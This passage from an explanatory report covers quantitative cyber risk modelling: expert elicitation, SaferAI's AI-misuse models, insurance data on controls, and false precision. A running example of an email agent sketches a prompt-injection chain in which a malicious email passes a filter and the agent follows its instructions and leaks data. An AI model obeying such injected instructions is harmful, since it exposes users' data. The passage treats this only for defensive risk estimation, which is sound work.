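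The FAIR Institute acknowledges that data on many controls are scarce, and recommends "calibrated subject matter expert estimates" until companies collect their own data. Data for models of AI risk are also scarce. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that the first such models must rely heavily on experts because many AI risks have little or no precedent. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates for the risks of nuclear power plants.

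One way to collect such estimates is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. For the mailbox agent, an expert might estimate a success rate of 1% and be 90% confident that it lies between 0.25% and 4%. The experts then discuss their reasons and make a second, private estimate. The discussion can reveal that two people understood "success" differently, and making the estimates privately reduces the pressure to agree with a senior colleague.

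None of this shows that the experts are calibrated. An analyst can test their calibration by asking them questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. If a calibrated expert answers 20 such questions with 90% ranges, about 18 should contain the right answer. An expert with only 10 correct ranges is almost certainly overconfident. A result of 16 is harder to interpret, because a perfectly calibrated expert would get 16 or fewer about 13% of the time.

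The analyst can then give more weight to experts who did well. In the classical model developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, an expert's weight depends on both calibration and how informative the ranges are, so experts can't earn a high weight by making every range very wide. The choice of weights can change the estimate a lot. If one expert puts the agent's success rate at 0.5% and another at 4%, equal weights give 2.25% and an expected loss of $225,000. Giving the first expert 80% of the weight lowers the rate to 1.2% and the expected loss to $120,000. The method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones, which is more plausible if the test questions concern security incidents than if they concern unrelated facts, such as the lengths of rivers.

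Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% in geopolitical forecasting contests. Better calibration may account for only part of that gain, since the score also rewards discrimination. The contest questions were also soon settled, whereas a security expert who estimates the chance of a rare breach may wait years to learn anything from the outcome. A training certificate does not show that the expert's estimate is right.

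### SaferAI's models of AI misuse

The most developed recent example comes from SaferAI, the organisation that examined AI companies' safety frameworks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The models cover attackers who misuse AI against ordinary organisations, but not attacks on AI systems, so they contain no estimate for prompt injection.

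Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers split an attack into necessary steps, such as gaining access and moving through the network, and estimated the chance of each step given success in the one before. Small changes in these chances compound. An attack with five steps that each succeed 60% of the time has a 7.8% chance of success, and raising the chance of each step to 70% more than doubles that to 16.8%.

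Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without AI from reports, past cases and expert review. They then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, using the IDEA protocol. Each had to provide 50 sets of estimates. Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for the other scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

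The AI systems available in October 2025, which have since been superseded, increased the expected annual damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios could therefore be too low.

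The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated risk fell. Murray and colleagues say this happened because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than in the estimates without AI. Narrowing a range that has a long upper tail lowers its mean, as it did for the mailbox agent's losses. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

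The researchers gave every human expert equal weight rather than weighting them by their answers to test questions. They also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. The correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. They point out that this compares experts with one another and does not measure calibration, because the whole group could be wrong. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

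A team modelling attacks on AI systems could reuse the method, but not the numbers. For the mailbox agent, the steps might be that an email gets past the filter, the agent follows the email's instructions, the agent's permissions allow the leak, and nobody stops the message in time. The team can measure several of these steps by attacking its own agent, whereas SaferAI's experts had to infer the effects on real attacks from benchmark tasks. The team would also need to add defences to the risk model, because Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses to AI-assisted attacks and assumed that attackers could get around the safeguards on AI models.

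### What insurance claims show about controls

Insurers have records of losses that most companies lack, as well as customers' answers to security questionnaires. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan, compared questionnaire answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted notices of incidents that led to no insured loss.

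For each control, the analysts calculated a "signal strength" by taking the share of organisations without the control that had a claim or notice and dividing it by the same share for organisations with the control. A value of 2 means that claims or notices were twice as common among organisations without the control.

| Control, as reported by the organisation | Signal strength | Share that had it |
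|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure configuration settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator privileges on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on devices | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

These ratios are better evidence than a vendor's rating because they come from real losses. Marsh McLennan treats them as effects of the controls, but the study design cannot establish that, because nobody assigned the controls at random and the analysts considered each one without adjusting for the others. The analysts acknowledge that the controls are correlated in practice, so a company cannot multiply the ratios to estimate the effect of using several.

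An invented example shows how misleading such a ratio can be. Suppose a control does nothing at all, but well-run companies are more likely to have it:

| | Well-run companies | Poorly run companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of a claim, with or without the control | 2% | 12% |
| Share with the control | 99% | 60% |

About 25 of the 951 companies with the control would have a claim (2.6%), compared with about 5 of the 49 without it (10.2%). The useless control would have a signal strength of 3.9, higher than that of every control in Marsh McLennan's table except the first. The first control is also the most exposed to this problem, because only 4% of organisations lacked it and they probably lacked many other controls too.

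The two rows on patching also suggest that management quality affects the results. Fixing critical flaws quickly should matter at least as much as fixing less severe ones quickly, yet it has a lower signal strength. The 24% of organisations with a seven-day target for high-severity flaws may simply have better security teams.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, had even stranger results. Requiring it for administrators had a signal strength of 0.85, meaning that organisations that did so had claims or notices more often. The ratio was 1.25 for requiring it for remote logins, and 1.44 for requiring it for remote logins, administrators and critical data together. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, reports that multi-factor authentication reduced the compromise of individual Microsoft accounts by 99%. It suggests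 that inconsistent use across an organisation, or more capable attackers, could explain the difference, but warns that Marsh McLennan's method is prone to spurious findings.

The review contains another sign of confounding. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does little to help a company restore its files, so the organisations that used it were probably better prepared in general. Company size could matter too, since one insurance study in the review found that revenue was the best predictor of claims. *SoK*, by Woods and Böhme, also shows how simple statistical relationships between security and harm can produce spurious results.

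The answers may be wrong, because respondents may not know about every exception and insurance applicants have a reason to give favourable answers. A "yes" is also weak evidence of what FAIR-CAM calls coverage and reliability. The 2025 edition of the research pays more attention to coverage and, according to Insurance Portal, found that security software on users' devices seems to work best when companies deploy it widely.

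Marsh reports that in the 2025 data, organisations that regularly practised their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. The drills may have helped contain intrusions before they became expensive, or organisations that were already careful may hold more drills. A study could better separate these explanations by comparing organisations of similar size and security, or by following the same organisations before and after they started drills.

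These ratios concern ordinary corporate security, so the mailbox team can't use them for its injection filter. But an insurer could ask customers the same questions about their AI agents, also ask how many agents each customer runs, and compare the answers with later claims.

### Do invented inputs give false precision?

The most serious objection to these models is that they make guesses look like measurements. The mailbox simulation gives the filter's mean saving as $54,991, but all four ranges behind that figure are invented. A manager may trust the figure more than a yellow cell in a risk matrix, although both rest on the same people's opinions. Running the simulation a million times would not help, because more draws reduce only the random error from sampling the ranges.

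The FAIR Institute replies that accuracy and precision are different. A range of $80,000 to $300,000 for someone's income is accurate if it contains the true figure, while a single figure can be precise and wrong. Analysts with poor data should therefore use wider ranges and show the uncertainty to decision-makers. Murray and colleagues add that publishing specific numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. Two people who both rate the mailbox agent "high risk" may not notice that one expects two successful attacks a year and the other expects twenty.

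This reply is good only if the ranges reflect the team's actual uncertainty and the decision-maker sees them. The ranges are judgements too, and the filter's value depended on how wide the team made the range for losses. The team should therefore report whether other reasonable ranges would change the decision. If they would, the model shows what the team needs to find out, which a single dollar figure would hide.

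The stronger reply is that the team can record its forecasts and check them later. No probability or dollar figure is calibrated until someone has compared it, or a set of forecasts made the same way, with what happened. This applies to a careful expert's estimate, a simulation's output and a number from commercial software.

One company will learn slowly from its own agent. Assuming successes are independent, the chance of a year without a successful attack is 67% if the filter stops 80% of attacks, and 20% if it stops only 20%. A quiet year is some evidence for the vendor's claim, but far from proof, and the company may have missed a leak. An insurer or software vendor with many customers could learn much faster. If it forecast a 10% chance of a successful attack within a year for each of 500 independent agents, it should see about 50 compromised agents, and 100 would show that the forecasts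 were much too low.

Dollar estimates take longer to test because rare events can make up much of the expected loss. A $1 million loss with a 2% chance each year adds $20,000 to the expected annual loss, but about 82% of ten-year records would contain no such loss. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

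No one appears to have published a comparison of a loss model's forecasts with later losses from attacks on AI systems. The FAIR Institute's AI guidance describes how to build the estimates. SaferAI's models concern a different risk and have not been compared with later losses either. The mailbox team can still use a loss model to compare the filter with narrower permissions if it treats the probabilities as uncalibrated. Before the agent goes live, the team should record the date, the forecast number of successful attacks and the range of losses, so that it can compare the forecast with the first year's results.
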